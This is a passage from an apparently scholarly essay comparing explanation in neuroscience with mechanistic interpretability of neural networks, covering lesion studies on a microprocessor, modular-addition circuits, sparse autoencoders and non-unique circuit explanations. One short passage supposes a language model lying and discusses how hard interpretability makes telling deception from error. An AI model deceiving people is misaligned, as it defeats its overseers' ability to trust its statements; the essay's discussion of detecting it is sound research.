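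Mechanists can reply to such examples by denying that the model explains anything, or by saying that it explains because it is an abbreviated description of a mechanism. The first reply is hard to defend for the finger equation, which predicts what would happen if the fingers moved faster. Woodward's theory requires an explanation to provide this kind of information.

### One cell by four standards

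We can now ask what it would take to explain why our simple cell prefers vertical bars.

| Standard | What would explain the preference |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | the connections that excite and inhibit the cell, and how it combines their signals |
| Functional analysis | how detecting edges contributes to a larger capacity, such as recognising objects |
| Optimal design | why responding to edges is an efficient way to represent natural scenes |
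| Dynamics | how the activity of the cell and its neighbours changes after the bar appears |

The model with weights 2, −1 and −1 meets only some of these standards. It predicts what the cell would do if we moved or tilted the bar. But a weight of −1 may stand for one inhibitory connection, for many, or for the combined effect of several stages between the eye and the cortex. Chirimuuta argues that models like this often fail Kaplan and Craver's requirement, because they describe the mathematical relation between stimulus and response rather than the biology that produces it. The model does suggest a wiring diagram, which anatomists can look for. It doesn't include time, so it wouldn't satisfy anyone who wants an explanation to describe the dynamics.

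I doubt that these standards are in competition. An anatomist could find every connection to the cell without knowing why a visual system should contain such cells, and the reverse is also possible. The standards conflict when someone offers one answer as the complete explanation, or claims to have explained how the cell works after explaining only what it is good for.

### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

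Nobody knows exactly how brains work, so it is hard to tell whether neuroscientists' usual methods lead to the right explanations. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried these methods on something that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip. The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used this chip, and an Atari games console used a near-identical version. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced how its transistors connect, and built a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain, with its 3,510 transistors as neurons and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as behaviours.

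They could also specify in advance what a good explanation would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on other parts of the chip. The arithmetic unit might then add the numbers in two small stores, called registers, and put the result in a third place. The processor repeats this cycle continually. Each part has smaller parts that do simpler things. For example, the arithmetic unit contains adders, which contain logic gates, which contain transistors. Electrical engineering students routinely learn all this.

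First they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the few hundred others stopped only one game. A neuroscientist who interpreted this as they would a similar result from an animal might conclude that one of these transistors was responsible for Donkey Kong.

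No transistor is specific to one game. Transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, and a game fails if it needs the operation that the missing transistor performed. For example, in binary, 1 + 2 is 01 + 10, which gives 11, or 3, without carrying. But 1 + 1 is 01 + 01, which requires carrying a 1 to get 10, or 2. Suppose we remove a transistor that does the carrying. A game that only ever adds 1 and 2 will run perfectly, while a game that adds 1 and 1 will get 0 and may crash. This result would suggest that the transistor is specific to the second game, when in fact it does the carrying for any program that needs it.

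The lesion results were correct, since *Donkey Kong* would not have started without that transistor. But this fact is too narrow to predict the effect on a fourth game, whereas someone who knew that the transistor handles the carrying could work out which programs would fail. The experiment supports the view that an explanation is deeper when it covers more cases, and it shows how easily a true causal claim about one case can suggest a false general one.

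Other methods had similar results:

- **Wiring.** An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found several "types", some of which did match different roles. Physically, the chip has only one type of transistor.
- **Tuning.** A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. None of the five that the researchers display is directly involved in setting that brightness. They suspect that the tuning reflected differences between stages of the game.
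- **Rhythms.** When they averaged activity over regions of the chip, they found oscillations that looked much like recordings from real brains. These were by-products of the computation.
- **Prediction between regions.** *Granger causality* tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another's future activity. The test correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, which stores results, but in at least one game it missed the influence in the other direction.
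- **Summarising the whole.** They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some patterns closely followed the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory.

The last result is a partial success, since both signals matter to how the chip works. But a researcher who didn't already know what the signals were for could not have told them from by-products such as the rhythms. Jonas and Kording conclude that more data will not be enough to understand the brain, since they had all the data there could be about the chip. They suggest that neuroscientists test new methods on systems like the chip before trusting them on brains.

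### Is the chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording themselves list many differences between brains and chips. Neurons are noisy and slow, work in parallel, come in hundreds of types, and typically have vastly more inputs than a transistor. Evolution produced the brain, and a small team designed the chip in a few years. Several of these differences ought to make the chip easier to understand, so the methods' failure on the chip is still worrying. Others could make the methods work better on brains. Jonas and Kording think the localisation of functions in the brain may be partly an illusion, but if brain areas do specialise more than transistors do, lesions and tuning curves should be more informative about brains.

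The 6502 differs from a brain in a way that seems to me especially important for the lesion results. It is a general-purpose machine, and *Donkey Kong* differs from *Pitfall* mostly in the program in memory, which the researchers didn't lesion. They were therefore unlikely to find either game in the transistors. A brain has no separate program that we could load into another brain, and it stores what it has learned at least partly in its connections, so damage might remove one skill and leave others intact. Neuroscientists still couldn't assume that it had, because many skills also share general-purpose parts.

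Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that we don't know what the brain's modules are, or whether the brain can be described hierarchically, as the processor can. If it can't, a method's failure to find the processor's hierarchy is not strong evidence about how well the method will work on the brain.

Krakauer and colleagues accept the result and blame the way the researchers treated behaviour. The data came from ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the game, including how the figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does. She would then ask what the processor must do to make this happen, and look for parts that do it. Without such a hypothesis, a researcher has no way to choose among the endless patterns in the data.

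Their best example is how barn owls find prey in the dark. A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain could use this time difference by sending the signals along paths of different lengths to neurons that fire only when both signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the right ear 100 microseconds early, the signals will coincide at the neuron whose path from the right ear takes 100 microseconds longer. The neuron that fires therefore indicates where the sound came from. Physiologists later looked for delays and coincidence detectors in the owl's brain and largely found them. They probably would not have recognised them from recordings of neurons without knowing what to look for.

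But gerbils also locate sounds, and their brains use a different algorithm and a different circuit. Someone who had reasoned only from the task, or from the owl, would have been wrong about the gerbil. Physiologists could use Jeffress's hypothesis to decide what to look for, but they still had to examine each kind of animal. So the example also supports the mechanists, who want evidence about the parts.

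### Understanding a network by how it learns

Many neuroscientists now use artificial neural networks as models of the brain. Networks that learn to recognise objects in photographs are better than earlier models at predicting the activity of neurons in the ventral visual stream, a series of brain areas involved in recognising objects. Critics complain that using these networks as models replaces one black box with another.

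In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) partly agree with the critics. They think we can only understand what we can describe compactly. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and Lillicrap and Kording suspect that nobody will. Researchers have tried to shrink networks that classify everyday photographs, but typically can't get below about 100,000 parameters, which is still far too many to understand. They can't get lower because the world is full of arbitrary facts. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, which we couldn't deduce from any general principle.

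We can, however, write the instructions for *making* such a network in under a hundred lines of code, specifying an objective to optimise, an architecture and a learning rule. Lillicrap and Kording argue that our understanding of artificial networks consists in knowing these instructions, and that it is useful because we can change them to build networks for new problems. They recommend that neuroscientists likewise study how brains develop and learn, and leave aside for now what each connection does.

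*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes a wider trend in computer science towards treating understanding as compression. Kepler, for instance, compressed two decades of observations of the planets into three laws. We can use these laws and a planet's present position to work out where it will be. The hundred lines of code that train a network don't compress it in this way, because we can't use them to work out what the network will do with a photograph unless we also have the millions of training examples and run the whole procedure.

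Thompson classes the learning procedure as part of an etiological explanation, because it concerns how the network came to have its abilities. Many neuroscientists instead want a constitutive explanation of how a brain recognises an object once it has learned to. On this reading, Lillicrap and Kording have identified which questions are easiest to answer, but have not shown that the others are illegitimate.

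It is also uncertain whether the brain's instructions are compact. Lillicrap and Kording note that human DNA contains at most 6 billion bits, which is more than three times the size of a network with 60 million weights at 32 bits each. But they argue that DNA is highly redundant and that most of our roughly 20,000 genes have little to do with storing information for brains, though they admit that nobody knows how much the rest of the DNA contributes.

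Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking every molecule, and many neuroscientists hope for a similar shortcut. Lillicrap and Kording think the analogy fails because molecules are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. But they also question their own pessimism, allowing that real brains might be simpler than artificial networks in some ways, such as being more modular, and that people may one day understand trained networks.

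### Prediction against understanding

Chirimuuta argues that as models of the brain have become better at predicting, they have become worse at helping scientists understand it. She uses the philosopher Henk de Regt's test, which counts a theory as intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. Gao and Ganguli (2015) use much the same test in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*.

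It is easy to say in general terms how the voting decoder for the motor cortex relates firing to movement. If the "left" neurons fire more, the cursor goes further left. But the decoder rests on false assumptions, such as that the neurons' preferred directions are spread evenly. Later decoders smoothed out noise by taking account of where the cursor was already heading. More recent ones use a recurrent neural network, which contains feedback loops, and in experiments they let people or animals reach the target faster. But the engineers who built the network can't say in general terms how it relates firing to movement.

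In vision, too, a trained network has predicted responses better than earlier models. The model of a simple cell as adding and subtracting light predicts responses to bars and dots fairly well but does badly on photographs. A second generation of models added inhibition between cells with different preferences but also did badly on natural scenes. Researchers then trained a network on recordings from retinal cells exposed to 25 minutes of moving images. Even when the training images were only random flicker, like television static, the network predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well.

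Chirimuuta doesn't expect better tools to remove the trade-off. The networks predict well because they capture a complicated function, and even written out, that function would have too many terms for us to see what would happen if we changed one. She limits the claim to networks like these, which are used only to find a function and whose layers aren't meant to correspond to parts of the brain. However, she expects similar trade-offs in other sciences that study complex systems outside the laboratory.

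She concludes that understanding can't require truth, because the false models are the ones that provide it. As with surrogate models, this doesn't follow if what scientists conclude from the false model is true. Here, that conclusion would be that a simple cell roughly adds and subtracts light *when the stimulus is a bar*. The more serious problem is that the efficient coding explanation is about natural scenes, where the cell doesn't compute the simple function accurately. If the approximation is bad enough there, efficient coding gives a good explanation of why the brain would compute that function, but the brain doesn't compute it.

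Scientists facing a trade-off between an accurate network and a simple model can also use both. They can run the network on thousands of images to find where the simple model goes wrong, then look for a better simple model.

Some neuroscientists would rather redefine understanding as the ability to predict and control. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a network model of the visual system to design images that pushed neurons towards chosen levels of activity. A barometer can predict a storm but can't be used to stop one, whereas this model can be used to control neurons, which is evidence that it has captured real dependencies between images and neurons. Chirimuuta objects that prediction and control would still leave us unable to say what the neurons compute or why. I think she is right that we shouldn't solve this problem by redefining understanding.

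### When does a network count as a mechanism?

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins think that some networks explain mechanistically how the visual system works. On their view, Kaplan and Craver were right to require that a model map onto the mechanism, but the mapping can be more abstract than one unit for each neuron. They describe suitable networks as "runnable abstractions". A model may leave out chemistry and cell types, but it must contain enough detail for us to run it and see it perform the task.

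They then ask how close the match should be, and answer by looking at how neuroscientists compare two animals of the same species. No neuron in one monkey has an exact counterpart in another, so researchers try to predict the activity of each neuron in the second monkey from a weighted combination of neurons in the first. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, describes how modellers use the same technique, linear regression, to predict the activity of neurons from the units of a network. It would be unreasonable to demand that a network match a monkey's brain more closely than another monkey's brain does.

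This test is stricter than comparing behaviour, which can't distinguish our two loan networks. Both of network B's hidden neurons are silent for an applicant with a high income and an earlier default, and for one with a low income, no savings and no default. In network A, the neuron for earlier defaults responds to the first applicant but not the second. No weighted combination of B's neurons could predict this difference, because they are silent for both applicants, so the test would correctly reject B as a model of A.

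It can also accept a network that works differently from the brain, because a regression with thousands of units to combine may fit a neuron's responses anyway. And a good match doesn't make the network intelligible. If Cao and Yamins are right, we could have a mechanistic explanation of vision that nobody yet understands. Mechanists may accept this, since they never made understanding part of the definition. Anyone who defines an explanation as whatever produces understanding would say we don't have one yet.

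### Explaining what brains and machines share

Thompson proposes to organise explanations by phenomenon rather than by kind of system. If a person and a network can both recognise faces, we should apply the same standard of explanation to both, even if the explanations differ. For example, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on a standard set of photographs classify images mostly by texture, while people classify them mostly by shape. We explain both kinds of decision by the features that the system detects, although those features differ.

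She also wants every why-question to specify a *scope*. Neurons in animals' brains and units in artificial networks often respond selectively to one class of object. We can ask why this happens in rodents, in networks that learn to classify, or in both. If we ask about both, the answer can't include anything that only one of them has.

The more systems an explanation covers, the less it can include about how any one of them works. To explain why owls and gerbils can both locate sounds, we can say that sounds reach one ear first and that both brains use the difference. If we only need to explain the owl's ability, we can add the delays and coincidence detectors. Sometimes two systems may share very little beyond the task. Thompson can accept this, because she doesn't claim that a shared ability must have a shared explanation. But it means that a successful explanation of a network's ability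 is at best a hypothesis about the same ability in the brain.

### Do deep networks explain the visual system?

Colaço and colleagues, a group of philosophers and neuroscientists that includes Craver, think this question has no answer as it stands. They offer five guidelines for improving it. People who disagree should define "explanation", say what about the visual system they want to explain, say which features of the network are supposed to explain it, ask how much explanatory information the network provides, and say how much of it must be intelligible and to whom.

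This treatment resolves some disputes. A critic may argue that networks don't explain vision because they rely on texture where people rely on shape. That is a good objection to a particular network as an explanation of how people categorise objects, but not to a different network offered as an explanation of why some images are easier to remember than others. Similarly, nobody thinks that one model explains everything about the nerve impulse. Scientists combine models of the channels, the voltages and the chemistry, and a network might contribute to an explanation of vision in the same way without being complete.

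The guideline on intelligibility separates two easily confused complaints. We may not understand how the network works, or we may not understand the regression that connects its units to neurons. Better tools for examining networks would help with the first problem, but they wouldn't help us understand what it means for a weighted sum of 500 units to predict the activity of a cell in a monkey's brain.

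Two people could follow all five guidelines and still disagree about whether an accurate model that no one understands is an explanation, because they define "explanation" differently and the guidelines don't specify which definition to use. Colaço and colleagues say they aren't trying to settle this.

The most useful guideline may be to say which features of the model one attributes to the brain, since an experiment can then show that the attribution is wrong. Modellers often claim that successive layers of a network correspond to successive areas of the visual stream. Sexton and Love tested this by replacing a network's own activity with recorded brain activity. If early areas correspond to early layers, activity from early areas should have worked best in early layers, but it reproduced the network's performance only when they put it into a later layer. A modeller who had matched the brain's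 stages to the network's layers would have to give up that match, but could still claim that the brain recognises objects in several stages.

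## Should artificial networks be explained the way brains are?

Neuroscientists use artificial networks to explain brains, and some computer scientists study these networks much as a neuroscientist would study a brain. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to find the representations and computations inside a trained network that cause its behaviour. Its goal is the kind of explanation that mechanists ask of neuroscience. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides such an explanation into a "what" and a "where". The "what" is a simple algorithm that follows the network's internal steps, and the "where" is the part of the network that carries it out, often called a *circuit*. For our small loan network A, the "what" would be to look for income or savings, look for a default, and approve if the first is found and the second is not. The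 "where" would be the network's two hidden neurons.

### A network that adds by rotation

The standard success story concerns a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on modular addition. This is addition that wraps round, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. They found that the network turns addition into rotation. On a 12-hour clock, the method would work like this:

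1. Turn each number into an angle. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine.
2. Add the angles, using identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. The total is 420°, which is the same position as 60°.
3. Give each possible answer a score, the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total. The answer 2 is at 60°, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

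The network never has to subtract 12, because a circle wraps round by itself.

A standard version of the task uses 113 numbers. On a circle with 113 positions, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so the right answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.998. The network gets a clearer result by adding the scores from several circles with different spacings. If each number on a second circle is 30 positions further round than the last, the right answer totals 2 and the best wrong answer about 1.90, so the lead grows from less than 0.002 to about 0.1. Mathematicians call these spacings "frequencies". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight of them in their networks.

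Finding these frequencies in the weights and activations would not show that the network uses them, so Nanda and colleagues also removed chosen frequencies and observed the effect. If the network adds by rotation, it should fail without the frequencies it relies on, and removing the others should do little harm. They took the results as confirmation that the network uses this algorithm. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a network with feedback loops, where interventions on the weights showed that high accuracy depended on these frequencies.

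The explanation also helped with a puzzle about training called "grokking", in which these networks improve late and rather suddenly on new examples. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. The network first memorised the sums, then gradually built the rotating circuit, and finally removed what it had memorised. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised answers had been interfering with the general method, so accuracy on new sums jumped only once the network had removed them. Lillicrap and Kording advised neuroscientists to study learning before trying to understand the finished system, but Nanda and colleagues explained the learning by first understanding the finished network.

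### The same sums by another method

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* recounts later findings that changing the training settings could make a network do the same sums by a qualitatively different mechanism. The original method became known as the "Clock", and one alternative as the "Pizza".

The Pizza method starts by averaging the two numbers' points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, which is half of 14. The point halfway between 1 and 1 is at 1, which is half of 2. Both sums are 2 on the clock, so the network has to treat the opposite directions 1 and 7 as the same answer. It also has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because the point halfway between them is near the centre and has hardly any direction. The network can compensate by using other circles, on which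 the same two numbers are closer together.

So a correct explanation of one network can be wrong about another that had the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* proposes that a single, more abstract algorithm covers the different solutions. The two findings are compatible because, as with the owl and the gerbil, whether two networks work "in the same way" depends on how much detail we include.

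### Why look inside?

Kästner and Crook make the philosophical case for this kind of research in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They think explainable AI has followed a "divide-and-conquer strategy", developing a separate method for each audience and situation. They accept that LIME and counterfactual explanations are useful, but argue that no number of such methods will explain how a system works as a whole. That requires knowing its *functional organisation*, meaning the organised activities of its components. What psychologists call functional understanding is nearly the opposite, because it leaves the components out.

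Their main example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heatmap might mark the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers found neurons inside the model that respond both to pictures and to written words. Once we know about these neurons, we can easily see why CLIP makes this mistake and predict others like it.

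We could also learn to predict the mistake by sticking labels on fifty objects. Knowing about the neurons adds a reason to expect the same pattern with objects nobody has tried. But we would still need experiments to find out how large a label must be for the network to respond to it instead of the apple.

Kästner and Crook's example of good research is a study of curve detection in the image classifier InceptionV1, by Chris Olah and colleagues. The team generated the images that most strongly activated each neuron, sorted the neurons into families, and traced their connections back towards the input. They found that simple edge filters feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but they could describe it in a few sentences.

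The team then tried to disprove their explanation by checking whether the neurons were detecting particular curved objects rather than curves in general. They tested them on artificial curves in different colours, with and without filling, and the neurons still responded. One researcher also built a curve detector by setting the weights by hand, following the description, and it responded much as the original did. This is good evidence that the description is detailed enough to produce the behaviour. The evidence that InceptionV1 itself produces it this way comes mainly from the connections.

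*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza 2026) describes the same study as an example of three steps that philosophers find in biology. Scientists decompose a capacity into simpler ones, locate each in some part of the system, and sometimes recompose the parts into a working model. Rabiza also considers whether a neural network is a mechanism. A strict mechanist wants an explanation to include every causally relevant detail, but a network is a mathematical object that computers usually simulate with operations on large tables of numbers, so its neurons don't correspond to separate physical parts. Rabiza answers that an account of the network is a "mechanism sketch" that deliberately leaves out the physical details. Such a sketch is enough for the loan applicant and usually for the developer, though Rabiza accepts that it won't help with faults that arise only when the program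 runs on a particular machine.

This research takes a lot of resources, but Kästner and Crook reply that findings about one model may carry over to others, because systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should tend to arrive at similar solutions. The Clock and the Pizza, two different solutions that networks can learn for modular addition, are a reason not to rely on this. They don't refute it, though, because modular addition is a simple task.

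### Does a network contain its own explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field more strictly in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In their view, an explanation belongs to the field only if it meets four conditions. It must be about the network itself, not a larger product such as a chatbot with a search tool. It must also refer to things that really exist in the network, give the causal steps without gaps, and be open to refutation.

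The definition rests on the assumption that a network that has learned to generalise already contains an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal version of this explanation the "ur-explanation". An account is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that it matches what happens at each layer of the network, as well as the output. By this standard, a description of loan network A would be unfaithful to network B, even though it gets all eight decisions right.

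Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the assumption with a well-known argument that the success of our best scientific theories in predicting new things would be a miracle if those theories were not roughly true. They apply this argument twice. If a network makes successful predictions about new cases, its representations probably correspond to something in the world. If a researcher's explanation successfully predicts the activations at every layer, it probably corresponds to what the network is doing. They cite the explanation of modular addition as one that meets this standard, and admit that some other explanations do less well.

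The argument is weaker for networks than for researchers' explanations. The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined did well on new posts partly because it relied on the word "Posting". Its success was no miracle, because the new posts had the same quirk as the old ones. If we reply that the classifier hadn't truly generalised, we need to know how well a network generalises before we can use the argument.

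It is also unclear why a network's contents should count as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every network has a trivial explanation, the complete record of its calculation for a given input, which is usually neither short nor illuminating. Their view depends on there being a better one that people can understand. They call this the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" and offer it as a conjecture, without arguing for it. It would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that no human could grasp. Kästner and Crook are more confident that scientists can invent any concepts they lack, as scientists have often done. The history of biology supports them up to a point, but it doesn't show that every system has a short description that new concepts could capture.

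### Which parts, and at what level?

Many networks have no neuron as easy to label as those in network A. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for more useful parts, called *features*. One tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each of the first one's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Rabiza describes a study by Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who used this tool to break down a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. These included features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human judge, who didn't know which were which, found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

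However, the researchers choose how many features to look for, and a larger number gives finer ones. A feature for legal language, for example, might split into one for contracts and one for court judgments. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that people often see this splitting as a problem because they assume that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know, without assuming that one of these levels is the true one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise choose a network's parts by how well they support prediction, intervention and causal understanding.

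Our purposes can determine whether we want one legal feature or two, but not whether the network uses them. A sparse autoencoder could find a pattern that has no effect on the output, and only an intervention would reveal this.

Williams and colleagues also point out that the word "feature" is ambiguous. It can mean a state inside the network, which philosophers call the *vehicle* of a representation, or what that state represents, its *content*. In loan network A, the second hidden neuron is a vehicle and its content is an earlier default. Researchers can find a vehicle and still be unsure of its content. If everyone with a default has also missed a phone bill, the neuron might represent the default, the missed bill, or general unreliability, and philosophers have competing theories about what determines which of these it represents.

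The difficulty is greater when researchers try to detect deception. Suppose they find an activation that occurs whenever a language model makes a false statement. They can't tell from this whether the model is lying or mistaken. They would first have to say which states lying requires, and then find out whether the model has them.

### Locating is not explaining

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that interpretability researchers are repeating a mistake that neuroscientists learned to avoid. They find a component that affects some behaviour and call this a mechanistic explanation, without saying what the component does. For example, researchers located factual knowledge in certain layers of a language model, but a later study found that knowing the location did not tell them where to intervene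 to edit a fact.

Vilas and colleagues propose that an explanation should cover four levels. They adapt the scheme from Marr, adding a level for the basic operations from which the network builds its algorithm. Their example is a model that completes the sentence "The capital of France is". At the computational level, the task is to supply the missing item, given a subject and a relation. One possible algorithm raises the scores of words connected with France and of words connected with "capital", adds the scores, and picks the highest:

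| | From "France" | From "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rome | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| wine | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The basic operation could be a lookup that retrieves words associated with a pattern in the input. At the implementational level, we would identify which layers perform this lookup.

Each level suggests tests of the others. If this algorithm is right and we block the contribution from "France", the model should still name a capital but should no longer prefer Paris to Rome. Vilas and colleagues want such tests to be *severe*, meaning that a false hypothesis would probably fail them. Researchers should also check whether an untrained network would pass the same tests, and try their methods on systems whose design they already know.

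### What better access changes

Someone who studies a trained network has advantages that neuroscientists can only envy.

| | Brain | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Access | recordings from some of the neurons | every weight and every activation |
| Repetition | no two trials are quite the same | the same input leads to the same calculation |
| Intervention | limited, and sometimes destructive | any change to any part, easily undone |
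| Objective | researchers have to infer it | developers chose the loss function |
| History | evolution, then a lifetime of experience | a training run that developers can record and repeat |
| Parts and levels | researchers choose them | neurons and layers are given, but researchers choose the useful parts |

Kästner and Crook give several of these advantages as reasons to expect more success with AI than with brains. A researcher need not worry that she failed to record the important neuron, that the animal was tired on the second day, or that a lesion damaged neighbouring tissue. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a language model only assigns probabilities to possible next words and that the system around it may then choose among them at random, so a chatbot's answers can vary even though the model's calculation is repeatable.

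But Jonas and Kording had the same access to their microprocessor, and that wasn't enough to work out what to look for. Vilas and colleagues make a similar point about attempts to map all the brain's connections, which many people had hoped would reveal how the brain works.

Explaining how networks do modular addition went better partly because mathematicians already had several ways to describe the task, including as rotation, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how to hold a conversation. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* says it studies such tasks because we know what a good solution should look like.

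Researchers who can intervene freely also risk studying states that no input could produce. In the network that adds by rotation, for example, a researcher could set both the cosine and sine of an angle to 1, though no angle has both values. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over whether some interventions work by activating "dormant pathways" that the network doesn't normally use. Researchers often copy activations from a run on another input. This avoids impossible values in any single part, but the combination may still be one that never occurs.

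Knowing a network's training objective gives limited help in explaining how the network works. The Clock and Pizza networks learned different methods for the same task, so the objective didn't determine the method. Most language models first learn by predicting the next word, and it would be hard to work out from this how they recall the capital of France.

Explanations that rely on evolutionary history are harder to apply to artificial networks. Biologists can explain a fawn's spots by their benefit to earlier fawns, but a trained network has no ancestors in this sense. Training does tend to strengthen whatever reduces the loss, though, and researchers can examine saved copies of the network to see when a part appeared and whether it helped. Vilas and colleagues warn that learning and evolution in animals differ from training in ways that nobody has yet worked out. We also can't assume that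 every part of a network has a function. During grokking, for example, the memorised answers remained for a while after they had begun to do harm.

Better access solves most measurement problems, but researchers still have to choose the parts, form hypotheses about what those parts do, and decide which networks the results apply to.

### Many mechanisms for one network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation would pass the field's own tests. They trained tiny networks on tasks such as XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks were so small that the researchers could list and check a vast number of possible explanations.

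In one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, a search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when everything else was removed. Each circuit had on average about 536 readings, or ways of assigning logical operations such as AND and OR to its neurons that fitted their activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. A second search started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places where the network might carry them out. It used an interchange test, which replaced some activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of fitting them to the network.

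A simpler example, not taken from their paper, shows how a neuron can have more than one reading. This network has two hidden neurons, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and answers 1 if *h*₁ − *h*₂ is more than 0.5:

| Inputs | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₁ − *h*₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

We have to decide which activations count as "on" before we can read a neuron as a logical operation. If 0.9 counts as on, *h*₁ computes OR. If only 1 does, it computes AND. Likewise, *h*₂ computes OR if 0.1 counts as on, and AND if it doesn't. XOR is "OR but not AND", so we can say that *h*₁ computes OR and *h*₂ computes AND, or the reverse, and both readings fit all four rows.

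An interchange test distinguishes the two readings. We run the network on the inputs 0, 1 but replace *h*₁ with its value for 0, 0. On the reversed reading, *h*₁ computes AND, which is 0 for both pairs of inputs, so the output should stay at 1. Instead, *h*₁ − *h*₂ becomes −0.1 and the output changes to 0, as we should expect if *h*₁ computes OR.

Such a test might exclude many of the 45,543 readings. But Méloux and colleagues did use interchange tests when they started from the algorithms, and more than one explanation passed. When they increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation that passed the interchange test.

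### Does it matter?

Some of this variety is harmless, because the test for circuits establishes that a part of the network *could* do the task alone, and several parts may be able to. If a building has two lifts that both go to the top floor, it would be a mistake to ask which is the real one. A developer who wants to stop the behaviour needs to know about the redundancy, because she would have to deal with every circuit that can produce it.

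Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that any explanation will do if it lets us predict and control the network. This would satisfy an auditor who only needs predictions, and some researchers have since adopted a similar attitude to the whole field. But it doesn't satisfy someone who wants to know which algorithm the network follows, and the two algorithms may also make different predictions in untested situations.

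The pluralism of Williams and colleagues doesn't remove the problem either. They defend using different descriptions for different purposes, but Méloux and colleagues fixed both the purpose and the kind of description and still found conflicting explanations. This result is a bigger problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who conclude that the ur-explanation is unique. Their argument from success could show that an explanation is roughly true, but not that no other is equally successful. They could reply that the full set of activations and their effects is unique, and that the rival explanations are simplifications of it. This is true of our small network, where *h*₁ carries more information than either OR or AND. But then the unique explanation looks much like the complete record they find unilluminating.

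Another reply is to make the tests stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including a causal reason for leaving any part out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would help much, because two different algorithms may be almost equally simple. They also recommend using several kinds of evidence together, as Vilas and colleagues do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares how networks implement their interpretations rather than the interpretations themselves, so researchers don't have to interpret each network fully first.

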